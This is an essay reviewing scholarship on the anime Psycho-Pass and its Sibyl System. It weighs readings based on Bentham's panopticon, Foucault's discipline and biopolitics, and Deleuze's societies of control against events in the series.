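# Gen Urobuchi's Psycho-Pass in academic studies of surveillance: panopticon, biopolitics and societies of control

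## What does Psycho-Pass depict, and who has studied its surveillance?

*Psycho-Pass* is a Japanese animated science-fiction series about policing in a future Japan. A network called the Sibyl System scans every citizen's mental state, and the police act on the results before anyone commits a crime. The studio Production I.G made the series. Gen Urobuchi wrote the first season and Naoyoshi Shiotani directed it, with Katsuyuki Motohiro as executive director. Fuji TV broadcast the season's 22 episodes between October 2012 and March 2013. Two further seasons and several films followed.

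Scholars of literature, law, politics and Japanese culture have used the series to study surveillance, drawing mostly on three writers. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon, a prison in which inmates never know whether anyone is watching them. The French philosopher Michel Foucault treated that prison as a model of how modern institutions train people, and later wrote about how governments manage the life and health of whole populations. His contemporary Gilles Deleuze thought the prison model was already becoming outdated. Since Sibyl is fictional, readers can judge how well each theory describes it only by what happens on screen.

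### How the Sibyl System works

The story takes place in 2112, when war and disorder have overtaken most other countries and Japan has cut itself off from them. In *Law and Algorithmic Futures in Psycho-Pass*, Siddiqui (2026) points out that Sibyl grew out of a wish for stability and efficiency, rather than being forced on this society from outside.

Everything Sibyl does depends on the cymatic scan, a fictional technique that reads a person's mental state from a distance. Scanners that resemble CCTV cameras monitor streets and buildings, and security drones patrol. The readings constantly update each citizen's psychological record, which the characters call a Psycho-Pass.

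Citizens look most at the Hue, the part of the record that shows their stress level as a colour. It becomes more opaque, or "clouded", as a person becomes more stressed or ill. Nakamura (2017), in *Emancipation in postmodernity*, a doctoral thesis on political thought in Japanese animation, describes people treating the Hue roughly as they might treat their weight. They carry testers, take supplements and envy friends who stay clear without trying. In the second episode, a holographic assistant shaped like a pink jellyfish tells the heroine that her colour that morning is powder blue and forecasts the city's collective stress like the weather.

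The Crime Coefficient is a number for how likely Sibyl judges a person to commit a crime. Hine (2024), in *Psycho-Pass*, an Indonesian article, sets out the bands:

- Under 100, the person counts as a law-abiding citizen.
- From 100 to 299, the person is a latent criminal, whom the police may stun and detain even if he or she has done nothing.
- At 300 and over, the police may kill the person on the spot.

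The series shows very little of how Sibyl turns a brain scan into a number, and most characters never ask. It does show that almost anyone can be given the label. Shusei Kagari, a member of the police team, received it when he was five.

Sibyl also decides what people do for a living. Everyone takes an aptitude test, which ranks them for particular employers and kinds of work. Santy and Soelistyo (2014), in *The Panoptic Sibyl System and the Dystopia in Gen Urobuchi’s Psycho Pass*, give the example of two friends in the second episode, one of whom earns an A for two government ministries and the other a C for manual work. Unemployment has become so rare that a police officer in the fourth episode is surprised that a murder victim had no job.

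A citizen whose Hue clouds over is supposed to seek counselling, medication or therapy. Once the Crime Coefficient passes the limit, treatment continues in an isolation facility. Nakamura describes Yayoi Kunizuka, a musician with a Sibyl licence whose record worsened as she became absorbed in her music. She lives under constant observation in a padded cell, where screens display her latest reading. The staff leave her alone if she keeps it steady, but the room releases sedative gas if it gets worse.

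Any latent criminal can in principle recover and be released, but few seem to. Santy and Soelistyo write that patients return to ordinary life once their record recovers, while Hine says that most latent criminals never recover, apart from those whom another person's distress has contaminated. Some latent criminals can also leave their cells by joining the police as Enforcers, who hunt other latent criminals under the command of an Inspector, an officer with a clear record. Other characters call the Enforcers hunting dogs.

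Inspectors and Enforcers both carry the Dominator, a gun permanently linked to Sibyl. When an officer points it at someone, the gun reads the target's Psycho-Pass and sends it to Sibyl, which returns a judgement. If the reading is below the limit, the trigger stays locked. Above the limit, the gun unlocks in a mode that paralyses the target or, from 300, in one that makes the target's body burst. A third mode destroys vehicles, drones and other hard targets, though officers can use it on people too. There is no trial, so the reading serves as the verdict, although a human still has to pull the trigger.

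In the first episode, a latent criminal takes a woman hostage, and her terror drives her own Crime Coefficient so high that the Dominator unlocks to kill her. The scan measures her distress regardless of who caused it. An Inspector on her first assignment stuns the Enforcer who is about to fire. The hostage then receives treatment, and her reading comes down.

### Three characters and a secret

That Inspector is Akane Tsunemori, whose Hue stays clear through almost everything she sees and who asks more questions about Sibyl than her colleagues do. The Enforcer she stuns is Shinya Kogami, a former Inspector whose Crime Coefficient rose past the limit after a colleague died horribly on a case. Both pursue Shogo Makishima, a well-read killer who arranges other people's murders and wants people to act on their own will again.

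Makishima is hard to catch because he is criminally asymptomatic. His scan stays clear even while he commits a crime, so the Dominator will not fire at him. He also finds a way to give others this immunity. In episode 14 his followers wear helmets that copy the clearest Psycho-Pass nearby, and one of them beats a woman to death in a busy street, in view of the scanners. Bystanders watch without intervening and later say they did not understand what was happening.

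Sibyl consists of 247 human brains wired together, though the public believes it is a computer. About 200 of the brains are connected at any one time to judge the whole country. Makishima learns this in episode 17 from Joshu Kasei, the head of the Public Safety Bureau, who is an artificial body through which Sibyl speaks. Most of the brains belonged to criminally asymptomatic people, many of them murderers. According to Alam's web essay on law and technology in the series, published by the arts organisation Mediamatic, the official reasoning is that such people lack empathy, so their judgement should be free of emotion. Sibyl invites Makishima to become another member, and he refuses.

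Kagari has already found the brains by accident, and Kasei has killed him for it, overriding the Dominator's normal judgement. Kogami deserts the police to kill Makishima himself. In episode 20 Sibyl reveals its nature to Tsunemori. She is appalled but keeps the secret, because she thinks society would collapse without Sibyl. She offers her help in exchange for Kogami's life. In the last episode Kogami kills Makishima and escapes, and Sibyl remains in power.

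### What Urobuchi contributed

Urobuchi was already well known for *Puella Magi Madoka Magica*, an award-winning animated series of 2011. According to Nakamura, he wanted *Psycho-Pass* to put the world of the American novelist Philip K. Dick into animation. In Dick's story "The Minority Report" (1956), as in *Psycho-Pass*, the police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

In a 2012 interview that Nakamura translates, Urobuchi denied that the series was a critique of a controlled society, though many of his interpreters assume it was. He described a world in which control saves people and makes them happy, but this happiness also produces distortions. Motohiro compared the setting to a mixture of Google and Disneyland. A darker reading is still possible, since a writer's intentions do not fix what a story means, but a scholar who calls Sibyl simply oppressive has to explain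 why so many of its subjects are content.

SF Encyclopedia's *Psycho-Pass* entry credits Makoto Fukami as a writer alongside Urobuchi. Characters in the series constantly quote and carry books. Hine reports that Urobuchi said at a convention in Singapore in 2013 that using literary works such as George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* was Fukami's idea. That remark concerns novels, so it leaves open which of the two writers brought in Foucault.

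### Who calls Sibyl a panopticon?

One scene matters most to scholars of surveillance because a character in it names their theory, the panopticon. He calls Sibyl a great prison, perhaps the worst form of panopticon, where a few guards can control many inmates. Hine attributes the words to Makishima and places them in episode 16, but Alam writes in the Mediamatic essay that Kogami imagines Makishima saying them.

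Alam is right about the speaker, and the scene is in episode 19. Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Transparent Shadow* page and The Fandom Post's *Psycho-Pass Episode #19* (2013) both place Kogami's visit to Joji Saiga in that episode, which the wiki says aired on 28 February 2013. Kogami visits Saiga, a professor who lives outside the city, for help in predicting Makishima's next move. According to Anime Feminist's *No Rest for the Wicked*, Saiga then asks Kogami to imagine Makishima at the table with them, and this imagined Makishima brings up Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* and the panopticon. Lost in Anime's *Psycho-Pass*, a review of the same episode, also mentions the imagined guest.

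The line is Kogami's guess at what Makishima would say. That makes it weak evidence of Makishima's own theory of Sibyl, even though Kogami understands him uncomfortably well, and weaker evidence of Urobuchi's. In the same conversation, Saiga draws on the sociologist Max Weber instead and describes Sibyl as a perfected bureaucracy, which rules through knowledge and expertise. So the writers knew the panopticon well enough to name it, and they included a rival description alongside it.

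Panopticon is also the name of a system in the story's background. Drawing on an official guidebook, Hine explains that Sibyl began between 2030 and 2049 as a supercomputer for matching people to jobs, and that a minister proposed replacing it with Panopticon, which would monitor traffic and economic activity. The traffic trial failed and the government kept Sibyl. Measurement of the Psycho-Pass began only in 2090. Alam calls Panopticon Sibyl's predecessor, which does not quite match Hine's account.

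### The three theories

Bentham set out the panopticon in a series of letters in 1787. Its cells form a ring around an inspector's lodge. The inspector can see into every cell, but blinds hide him from the prisoners. Prisoners can never tell whether he is looking, or is even there, so they have to behave as though he is watching. The plan appealed to Bentham partly for its economy, because one inspector could manage a great many people. He recommended it for factories, workhouses, hospitals and schools as well as prisons.

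In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Foucault took Bentham's panopticon as the clearest diagram of what he called disciplinary power, which trains individuals. A school, barracks or factory keeps people under observation, measures each of them against a norm, and examines, ranks and corrects those who fall short. The panopticon makes this process nearly automatic. Inmates can always see the tower but cannot tell whether anyone is in it, so they begin to watch and correct themselves. Most writers on *Psycho-Pass* look for this self-surveillance. In Foucault's account, discipline operates largely in enclosed places and aims to change the people inside them.

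Foucault introduced biopolitics, a form of power exercised over populations, in the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976) and in lectures of the same period. Kings showed their power by taking life. Modern governments also try to foster it, using statistics, public health and insurance to manage births, illness and life expectancy. Foucault asked how governments devoted to fostering life could still kill. His answer centred on racism, which divides a population into those the state protects and those it treats as a danger to the rest. In lectures soon afterwards he developed the wider idea of governmentality, which is central to Nakamura's reading. Governing, in this sense, means shaping what people choose to do, which requires that they have some freedom to choose.

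Deleuze's "Postscript on the Societies of Control" appeared in French in 1990 and in English in the journal *October* in 1992. Deleuze argues in it that the enclosed institutions Foucault described are breaking down. He compares an enclosure to a mould that gives people a fixed shape, and control to a mould that keeps changing, which he calls a modulation. School, for example, gives way to lifelong training that nobody finishes. Disciplinary societies identified a person by a signature and a number in a register, while societies of control use a password, a code that grants or refuses access. The individual becomes a "dividual", Deleuze's term for a bundle of data that institutions can divide, sort and recombine. He also cites a city imagined by his collaborator Félix Guattari, where residents open barriers with an electronic card that may stop working on a given day or between certain hours.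 Hine quotes another of Deleuze's examples, the motorway, where people drive about freely while remaining under perfect control.

### Who has applied them

Academic writing on *Psycho-Pass* is scattered and varies in authority. Nakamura's thesis, defended at Leiden University on 14 March 2017, has a full chapter on the series. Santy and Soelistyo's article, published on 23 February 2015, belongs to the 2014 volume of *Kata Kita*, a journal for student research. The article grew out of Santy's thesis, which Soelistyo advised. *This is a disease called serenity* (Stevanović, 2024) appeared in a Serbian arts journal. None of the works in the table below appeared in *Surveillance & Society*, the specialist journal of surveillance studies.

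Scholars of law and criminology have also studied the series. Mark Wood's "Algorithmic Tyranny" (2019), in the journal *Crime, Media, Culture*, examines how turning crime into data helps make social control more invasive, and Daniel Hourigan has analysed the view of justice in the first two seasons. In Turkey, Türetgen's *Suç Katsayısı Sıfır* ("Crime Coefficient Zero", 2021) examines the Sibyl System, and *Cyber Crime and Surveillance in Science Fictional Animes* analyses the narrative structure of six first-season episodes. Other work uses different frameworks. Jasmine Holthaus's University of Kansas thesis (2023) studies alienation through glitch theory and actor-network theory, and Harly and Limanta's *The Paradoxical World of Psycho-Pass Anime Series* (2021) starts from theories of utopia and dystopia.

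The table lists the studies that rely on Bentham, Foucault or Deleuze. Several also draw on the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who wrote about the "state of exception", in which a government suspends the law.

| Author | Year | Venue | Kind | Language | Theory | Instalments read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santy and Soelistyo | 2014 (published 2015) | *Kata Kita* 2(1) | Journal article, student research | English | Panopticon, by way of Foucault | First season |
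| Nakamura | 2017 | Leiden University | Chapter of a doctoral thesis | English | Foucault: discipline, biopower, governmentality | First season |
| Hine | 2024 | *Retorik* 12(1) | Journal article | Indonesian | Deleuze's society of control; Foucault; Agamben | First season |
| Stevanović | 2024 | *Zbornik radova Akademije umetnosti* 12 | Journal article | English | Foucault: panopticism and resistance | Urobuchi's series |
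| Siddiqui | 2026 | *Law, Technology and Humans* 8(2) | Journal article | English | Foucault's panopticon and biopower; Weber; Agamben | Three seasons and the films |
| Alam | No date | Mediamatic | Web essay | English | Foucault; Deleuze; Agamben | First season |

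## Is the Sibyl System a panopticon?

Santy and Soelistyo argue that the Sibyl System is a panopticon. They take six features of the panopticon from Foucault and look for each in the first season, reasoning that if Sibyl has all six, it is a panopticon, whatever its form and technology. They blame these features for most of what is wrong with Sibyl's society.

### The six features

Santy and Soelistyo begin with the rule that power should be "visible and unverifiable", which Foucault attributes to Bentham in *Discipline and Punish*. They compare Sibyl's scanners to the panopticon's tower because citizens can easily see the scanners but, with no fixed schedule, can't know when the next reading will come. They cite a scene in episode 2 in which a man at a shopping mall has a sudden criminal thought and a scanner detects it immediately. The scene shows how quickly the scanners work, but nobody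 in it wonders whether a scanner is on.

Sibyl's power is also automatic and impersonal, much like the panopticon's. Foucault writes that almost anyone can operate the panopticon and that the watcher's motive makes no difference, even if it is a child's malice or a taste for spying. In episode 17 Kozaburo Toma, one of the brains in the network, admits to an infinite pleasure in having the world under his rule, yet citizens obey him without knowing anything about him. In episode 20 Sibyl declares that in a completed system nobody questions the operator's will. However, the prison governor's servants could run Bentham's tower, whereas Sibyl recruits its members from a very rare kind of person.

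The "royal menagerie" takes its name from a building at Versailles, where the king's octagonal room looked out on seven cages of different animals. According to *Discipline and Punish*, Bentham's design is also used to classify, letting a teacher or foreman observe people separately and map their aptitudes. Santy and Soelistyo see a counterpart in the aptitude test and grades that Tsunemori and her friend discuss in episode 2.

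Foucault also calls the panopticon a laboratory, where the authorities could try out medicines, punishments and teaching methods and compare the results. Santy and Soelistyo give the isolation facilities as an example, where staff monitor latent criminals and give them therapy, but cite no particular episode. The example fits only partly, because the staff try to correct people but don't compare treatments.

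Santy and Soelistyo match Sibyl's functions almost item by item to Foucault's list of the panopticon's uses. Sibyl treats and confines latent criminals, steers students into careers and transfers workers whose records cloud over. They cite the surprise over the unemployed murder victim in episode 4 as evidence that Sibyl puts everyone to work.

As evidence of the system's economy, they cite Kasei's remark in episode 17 on how few brains it takes to judge the whole country, and the alarm that summons the police as soon as the scanner picks out the man in the mall. But Sibyl saves labour by having its brains and computers process everyone's readings, whereas Bentham's inspector can manage many prisoners because they control themselves even when he is absent.

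The last feature is efficacy, which Foucault attributes to prevention, continuous operation and automatic mechanisms. Santy and Soelistyo return to episode 2, where Sibyl detects a criminal thought before any crime and the police work night shifts to respond at any hour. They also borrow Bentham's phrase "power of mind over mind", because citizens who know that a computer can read them try to keep their readings clear. Foucault, though, meant by prevention that the possibility of being watched puts pressure on people before they offend, so the authorities rarely have to step in, whereas in episode 2 Sibyl sends armed police.

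A more general weakness of their method is that many institutions are economical, run all day and serve several purposes without being panopticons. Self-surveillance distinguishes the panopticon from these, so if Sibyl's citizens do not watch themselves, the other similarities are weak evidence that Sibyl is one.

*Bilim Kurgusal Animelerde Siber Suç ve Gözetim* (Kılınçarslan, 2018), the Turkish article on cyber crime and surveillance, repeats all six features from Santy and Soelistyo, whom it credits, so it gives their argument no independent support. It adds the "ban-opticon", a concept from a book by the sociologists Zygmunt Bauman and David Lyon. In a ban-opticon, the authorities profile a minority as unwanted because of what its members might do, exclude them, and treat everyone else as normal. The concept describes latent criminals well, but it explains less well how everyone else under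 Sibyl learns to behave.

### How citizens watch themselves

The evidence for self-surveillance is stronger than the mall scene suggests. Foucault's inmate becomes "the principle of his own subjection", and Sibyl's citizens likewise manage their own moods. They mostly test their Hue, take supplements and seek therapy without being told to, because they know they can lose a job or their freedom over a bad reading.

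This habit can be cruel to people who have done nothing wrong. In *The Horror of Serenity*, an article on the sublime in the series, Holcombe discusses Yoshika Okubo, a schoolgirl whose stepfather sexually harasses her. She tries to bear it, but her Hue gradually darkens. If it gets too dark, the authorities will lock her up as a latent criminal.

In the doctoral dissertation *Totalitarian Algorithms and Algorithmic Totalitarianism* (University of Szeged, Hungary, 2024), Hamrouni explains self-surveillance by comparing the scanners with the telescreens in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A telescreen's camera and microphone pick up whatever happens in the room, but citizens cannot tell when the Thought Police are looking or listening, so they behave as though someone is always watching. Hamrouni argues that scanners in streets, drones, factories and shop entrances have the same effect, because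 each one reminds people of the police behind it. According to Hamrouni, the man in the mall gives himself up when the Enforcers arrive because he knows what their weapons can do.

Hamrouni also writes that citizens have accepted the scanners so completely that they hardly notice them. This is hard to reconcile with Foucault's claim that inmates are conscious of being visible. Perhaps people keep up habits they first formed out of fear, but then fear no longer explains their daily behavior.

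In a section called "Beyond Panopticism", Hamrouni discusses the Nona Tower, which houses Sibyl. It is the tallest structure in Tokyo, with seventy storeys and a radio mast, and both Hamrouni and Kılınçarslan treat it as the counterpart of Bentham's tower. The likeness is mostly symbolic, because Sibyl's brains are in a twenty-level basement and scanners carry out the surveillance. Hamrouni also quotes the panopticon speech in episode 19 as Makishima's own, although Kogami only imagines him giving it.

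Hamrouni concludes that Sibyl more closely resembles a "super-panopticon", the critic Mark Poster's term for databases that profile people as they go about their lives, without any need for walls. This fits the constantly updated Psycho-Pass well. But Poster describes databases as working "surreptitiously", while Bentham's prisoners have to see the tower. Sibyl has features of both, since its scanners are in plain view and its calculations are hidden.

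Stevanović calls Sibyl an embodiment of the panopticon too. According to the abstract, her article examines how Sibyl keeps control and then reads the characters' actions as forms of resistance, using Foucault's essays on struggles against authority. A story about people who defy Sibyl can still have an imperfect panopticon at its centre, because Foucault describes the mechanism in its ideal form, leaving out any "obstacle, resistance or friction".

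### What makes this society a dystopia?

Having identified Sibyl as a panopticon, Santy and Soelistyo name five things that make its society dystopian and give a cause for each:

- Citizens lack freedom because the aptitude test ignores what they want. In episode 6 Rikako Oryo, a schoolgirl who murders her classmates, tells Okubo that people have to be satisfied with a happiness forced upon them.
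- The test also creates inequality. During the riots in episode 15, a student who has just killed two honours students blames Sibyl for leaving people like him with no chance of a decent job.
- Citizens become like sheep, because the test plans their lives and Sibyl's efficiency means they need not worry about crime. In episode 2 Kagari is amazed that Tsunemori became an Inspector to find out why she was born.
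- Some people die of eustress deficiency, which Santy and Soelistyo attribute to unverifiable watching.
- Criminally asymptomatic people slip through a loophole in the scan. Sibyl deals with them by making them members, which leaves it with a secret that could destroy its impersonal authority.

Surveillance explains too little of this to support the argument. If Sibyl switched off every scanner and kept the aptitude test, citizens would still lack freedom and equality. Foucault counted classification as part of discipline, so the test belongs in a Foucauldian reading, but it would work equally well without a central watchtower. The loophole is a failure of measurement. Santy and Soelistyo trace only eustress deficiency directly to the panopticon's way of watching.

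"Eustress" means good stress, the kind that motivates people and, according to Santy and Soelistyo, stimulates the immune system. People with eustress deficiency become calm and unresponsive, and usually die of heart failure. Santy and Soelistyo attribute the illness to constant pressure, which they say is more than people can handle. Citizens never know when a scanner will read them, so they try to avoid all stress, including the stress they need.

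To support this, they quote a speech from episode 7 in which Makishima gives a different explanation, that the patients feel too little pressure. He says that once checks became routine, people's sense of stress grew so numb that some could no longer recognise stimulation. These people, he says, became living corpses, and then their nervous systems shut down.

The story of Oryo's father supports Makishima. In Holcombe's account, he painted disturbing pictures of broken female bodies to make people aware of their own cruelty. When Sibyl took over everyone's mental care, he welcomed the change and stopped painting, but part of him remained uneasy that people no longer had to take responsibility for themselves. He came to overuse the stress treatments that quieted this unease, and died after his brain deteriorated from lack of stimulation. Psycho-Pass Wiki, a fan reference site, likewise attributes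 his death to a life without stress, too much mental care and the loss of a reason to live.

So the text supports numbness as the cause of death. Pressure may still play a part earlier, since people who fear a clouded Hue have a reason to take too much treatment. But this does not fit Oryo's father very well, because he was troubled by his loss of responsibility, and Holcombe mentions no fear of the scanners. His daughter calls the disease serenity, a death that people have wished on themselves, and Stevanović uses a version of that line as her title. Foucault's inmate has an "anxious awareness of being observed", whereas someone dying of eustress deficiency is no longer anxious about anything.

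### Where the match breaks down

Being unable to tell when one is watched only matters if the watching sometimes stops, and the studies are inconsistent about whether it does. Santy and Soelistyo say that citizens cannot tell when the scanners will assess them. Yet they quote Kasei's claim that Sibyl can "continuously monitor and judge" every person in the country, and they list round-the-clock operation among its strengths. Hamrouni describes the scanning as intermittent in one place and constant in another. In episode 4, the veteran Enforcer Tomomi Masaoka says that street scanners record anyone who leaves home, so it is virtually impossible to make a trip without leaving a trace. On balance, the series suggests that the scanning never stops, at least in public places.

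If so, citizens can be sure that Sibyl is watching, and this certainty may make them control themselves all the more. Foucault allows for this when he writes that what matters is that the prisoner knows he is observed, and that the authorities do not need to observe him all the time. Sibyl can therefore produce the panopticon's main effect without the uncertainty that made Bentham's design so cheap. Citizens still cannot predict their score, because they do not know how Sibyl calculates it.

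A more serious difference is that Sibyl measures people's mental states. A prisoner who hates the prison can still behave well in sight of the tower. Orwell's Winston Smith puts on an expression of quiet optimism when he faces the telescreen, but that would not change the result of a cymatic scan. Okubo can keep silent about her stepfather, but she cannot decide to have a clear Hue, and worrying about the reading may even make it worse.

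Sibyl reaches the mind directly, which a defender of the panoptic reading could say was always the aim of discipline. But discipline also teaches people that they will be safe if they behave correctly. In *Psycho-Pass*, good conduct does not protect the hostage in the first episode, and murder does not cloud Makishima's record. Citizens instead manage their feelings with pills, therapy and pleasant surroundings, which is a different skill from obeying rules.

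Sibyl also differs from the panopticon in its secrecy. In *Discipline and Punish*, any member of the public may enter the panopticon's tower, watch the inmates and see how the staff work. Bentham expected this to prevent tyranny. Visitors would also make the panopticon more effective, since more watchers would make the prisoners more anxious. Sibyl could not survive such visits. Moving steel walls can seal off its basement, and Kasei kills both Kagari and Makishima's associate Choe Gu-sung after they see the brains. Choe had filmed the brains and meant to release the video.

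Santy and Soelistyo concede that Sibyl's power would stop being automatic and impersonal if the truth about the system came out. This weakens their claim that its power is impersonal, because in Foucault's account it doesn't matter who is in the tower. Sibyl's secrecy is a stronger objection to calling it a copy of Bentham's plan than to saying that people under it watch themselves, since they can do that whether or not they are allowed to inspect the watchers.

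### Obedience without thought

In *Mindless happiness*, published in *Japan Forum*, Filippo Cervelli argues instead that the citizens obey because they have stopped thinking critically. Sibyl chooses their work and even coordinates their love relationships and marriages. The government has banned the study of history, and the universities are gone. Cervelli connects this with "presentism", the French historian François Hartog's term for a condition in which only the immediate present seems to matter. People who cannot compare their society with an earlier one or imagine a later one keep performing their assigned roles, and they are comfortable enough not to ask why.

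In a 2014 interview that Cervelli translates, Urobuchi described the setting as a "world where peace is kept by not making people think". This is better evidence of what he had in mind than the panopticon speech, because he was speaking for himself about the whole setting.

The bystanders who watched the helmet murder in episode 14 without understanding it are probably the best evidence for this view, though Cervelli does not discuss the murder. Nobuchika Ginoza, Tsunemori's fellow Inspector, explains that citizens no longer have to be cautious of strangers because Sibyl has verified everyone they meet. Lost in Anime's review of the episode compares the bystanders to deer raised without predators, which would not know to fear a wolf.

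The bystanders' testimony suggests that they did not recognise the danger. This counts against one possible panoptic explanation of the scene, that they suppressed their alarm because it would cloud their Hues, since they would first have had to recognise the danger. Santy and Soelistyo themselves conclude that people did not see the killing as a crime because Sibyl had not judged the killer to be a criminal. Their article thus describes some people who are made ill by the pressure of being watched and others who are so trusting that they cannot recognise a murder.

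Foucault's account of discipline makes the bystanders even harder to explain. He writes that schools, armies and workshops came to use discipline to make people more capable, and quotes a recommendation in a French report of 1791 that primary schools give a child "an observant eye". Sibyl's citizens have lost an ability that almost everyone has without training. They watch their own Hues closely and leave judging other people to the scanners.

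Cervelli's account also needs some qualification. In episode 17 Kogami, citing the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, says that people did notice the dangers of their society but pretended otherwise to keep their sanity. This pretence takes some thought and is close to the mood management that the panoptic studies describe. Cervelli does not reject Foucault either. The article quotes Makishima's remark in episode 21 that everyone is tame and content in a small prison cell, and connects it with the panopticon. Makishima does say this, unlike the speech in episode 19. The comparison with the panopticon is apt because the side walls of Bentham's cells keep prisoners from seeing one another.

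Cervelli sets the panopticon alongside environmental control, an idea the Japanese critic Hiroki Azuma developed from Deleuze's essay on societies of control. Under environmental control, an information network determines who counts as legitimate, whether or not people have absorbed any rules. The helmet murder fits this closely. No alarm sounds because the scanners read the killer as a law-abiding citizen, even though he has not learned to behave and the bystanders have not learned to judge him.

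## Does "society of control" describe it better?

The helmets in episode 14 work like stolen passwords in Deleuze's society of control. Deleuze wrote in the "Postscript" that the computers of such a society would be open to piracy, as the machines of disciplinary societies had been open to sabotage. Alam, Hine and Siddiqui all turn to Deleuze for things the panopticon seems to leave out.

### Alam's objections to the panopticon

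In the Mediamatic essay, Alam argues that the panopticon does not explain how algorithmic control works. A guard in a tower has human biases, but the public believes Sibyl has none. Alam also points out that the series names another system Panopticon, which the government abandoned, and suggests the writers may have seen the theory's limits.

Neither point is strong. Foucault thought the panopticon would work whoever was in the tower, even a biased guard, and Alam accepts that Sibyl's impartiality is a fiction. The abandoned system was meant to monitor traffic and the economy, so it had more in common with Deleuze's motorway than with Bentham's prison, and its failure is weak evidence for or against Foucault's account.

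Alam is more persuasive about what Sibyl does with its readings. Alam takes from Deleuze the idea that the mechanisms of control form a single, constantly varying system whose language is "numerical". This idea fits a country where numbers determine work, treatment and policing, but Alam does little more with Deleuze than quote him. The argument draws more on the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli, who thinks that societies once governed by law, and later by norms of health and behaviour, are entering an age of pattern recognition and anomaly detection.

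In *Abstract of my talk at Transmediale 2015*, Pasquinelli explains that an algorithm searches a mass of data for one kind of thing, such as suspicious keywords in a surveillance network or buying trends on a stock market. An anomaly can stand out only against an existing pattern. In *The Machinic Temporality of Metadata*, Celis (2015) presents Pasquinelli's "societies of metadata" as a new stage of what Deleuze called control.

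This helps to explain Sibyl's mistakes. The hostage in the first episode is harmless, but her terror gives an abnormal reading. Makishima is abnormal by almost any human standard, but not in what the scan measures. However, the series never shows whether Sibyl learns its patterns from the population's data, as the algorithms Pasquinelli describes do.

### Hine's motorway

Hine makes a fuller case for Deleuze, starting from the claim that data now stands in for the person. Hine borrows the philosopher Rosi Braidotti's phrase "becoming machine" for the way technology becomes part of who people are. Hine's example is Toyohisa Senguji, the head of a cybernetics company, who has replaced his whole body except his brain. In episode 9, Senguji argues that anyone who entrusts daily life to electronic devices is a cyborg too, because a portable device is already like a second brain.

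Senguji's new body does not free him from Sibyl. According to Hine, Sibyl can analyse other information in place of the biometric data from his old body. The police likewise act on people's data without giving them a chance to explain it. Hine concludes that Sibyl treats people as collections of statistics, which is close to what Deleuze meant by a dividual.

Hine uses the motorway to explain how such people can be controlled without feeling confined. Deleuze gave the example in a 1987 lecture on cinema, where he said that building a motorway multiplies the means of control without shutting anyone in. Most of Sibyl's citizens likewise go out, shop and meet friends without interference from the scanners, as long as their readings are good.

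Yet Hine also writes that citizens look after their stress levels because they are afraid of becoming latent criminals. Regulating oneself out of fear is the panopticon's effect, whereas drivers on Deleuze's motorway are supposed to feel free.

Another part of Hine's account of Deleuze fits the series badly. Hine explains that a trade union could confront a factory owner because the two sides met in an enclosed place and the workers knew who their opponent was, whereas in a society of control the opponent is much harder to identify. In the series, however, Makishima and Choe break into Nona Tower to find Sibyl, which is housed there. Control spread across many institutions could not be switched off in one place, but in the last episode Tsunemori tells Sibyl that someone will one day come and switch off the power in its room.

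### The comparison with social credit

Hine presents China's social credit project, which the government launched in 2014, two years after the series began, as a real counterpart to Sibyl. Hine describes a pilot in Rongcheng that gave each resident 1,000 points and a grade from A+++ to D. Residents with more than 1,050 points counted as model citizens, while those with fewer than 599 went on a public blacklist. People with low grades could lose credit or management jobs.

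This was a local experiment, and Hine writes that in 2022 the government was still working on a law to deal with the project's fragmentation and vagueness. The pilots did not grow into a single national score for citizens. The nationwide measures rely mainly on records and blacklists, many aimed at companies or at people who ignore court judgments.

The comparison with Sibyl is therefore weaker than Hine suggests. Hine's description of rewards for people who comply also implies that Rongcheng's residents could improve their scores by behaving differently, whereas good conduct under Sibyl does not guarantee a good reading.

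Some of Hine's other examples are closer to Deleuze. Hine reports that the German credit agency Schufa may lower people's ratings because their neighbours have bad credit, and that some Australian insurers offer cheaper life cover to customers who share data from their fitness trackers. Hine describes surveillance in Western democracies as a kind of exchange, in which people give up data to get a service. No central authority runs all these schemes, whereas Sibyl is much more centralised.

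### Is truth-telling a way out?

Hine proposes parrhesia as a response, a Greek term for frank speech that Foucault discussed late in his life. The speaker tells the truth out of duty, despite the danger, rather than flattering or staying silent. Hine thinks Tsunemori sets the example, because she stays inside the system, watches it and criticises it. Kogami and Makishima also reject Sibyl, but both resort to killing.

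Tsunemori's last conversation with Sibyl supports this. She tells Sibyl that it has no future, although it could have her killed, much as a courtier in an ancient story might speak frankly to a tyrant. But she keeps Sibyl's secret from the public, where the truth would matter most. Choe, who meant to release his video of the brains, comes closer to the disclosure that Hine recommends, although he was helping a murderer.

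Hine pairs Deleuze's diagnosis with Foucault's remedy, parrhesia, but the two are not obviously compatible. Deleuze told the Italian philosopher Antonio Negri in a 1990 conversation that money had thoroughly corrupted speech and communication, so he might not have recommended parrhesia. He suggested creating "vacuoles of noncommunication", gaps that control could not reach. Saiga's house outside the city is perhaps the nearest thing to one in *Psycho-Pass*.

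### Can a score create crime?

Mark Wood's "Algorithmic Tyranny" considers what such scores mean for criminology. According to Siddiqui, Wood builds on the media scholar John Cheney-Lippold's idea of "measurable types", categories that a computer assigns by matching people's data to a template. These templates limit who a person can be. A security agency's computer might label someone a terrorist because their phone records resemble a terrorist's, whatever they have done. "Latent criminal" is also a measurable type, which is why Kagari could be labelled one as a small child.

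Siddiqui reports that Wood also stresses the "criminogenic" power of algorithms, meaning their power to produce crime. Sibyl produces criminals partly by definition, since anyone whose reading is too high becomes a latent criminal. A stronger version of the claim is that the label changes what people do. Hine describes people who believe the label has ended their careers and hopes of marriage, and who then give up all restraint. Siddiqui calls latent criminality a self-fulfilling prophecy in many cases.

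The first episode only partly supports this. The hostage-taker decides to go ahead with his crime because Sibyl has already settled his future, but Siddiqui adds that he was going to commit it anyway. Sibyl's label may have removed his last reason to stop without giving him the idea.

The Enforcers are evidence on the other side, because most of them do their jobs even though they are labelled latent criminals and carry guns. Siddiqui finds that latent criminals are often more relaxed than Inspectors, who live in fear of their own Hues clouding. So the label seems to do the most harm to people who still have something to lose or have just lost it.

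Hine lists three ways in which Wood thinks science fiction can help criminologists: archaeology, pedagogy and a greater capacity for reflexive governance. Archaeology here presumably means uncovering the assumptions behind present-day crime control, and reflexive governance usually means that governments examine the effects of their own methods. *Psycho-Pass* suits the last of these uses well, because Sibyl's police cannot independently check whether the scores are right.

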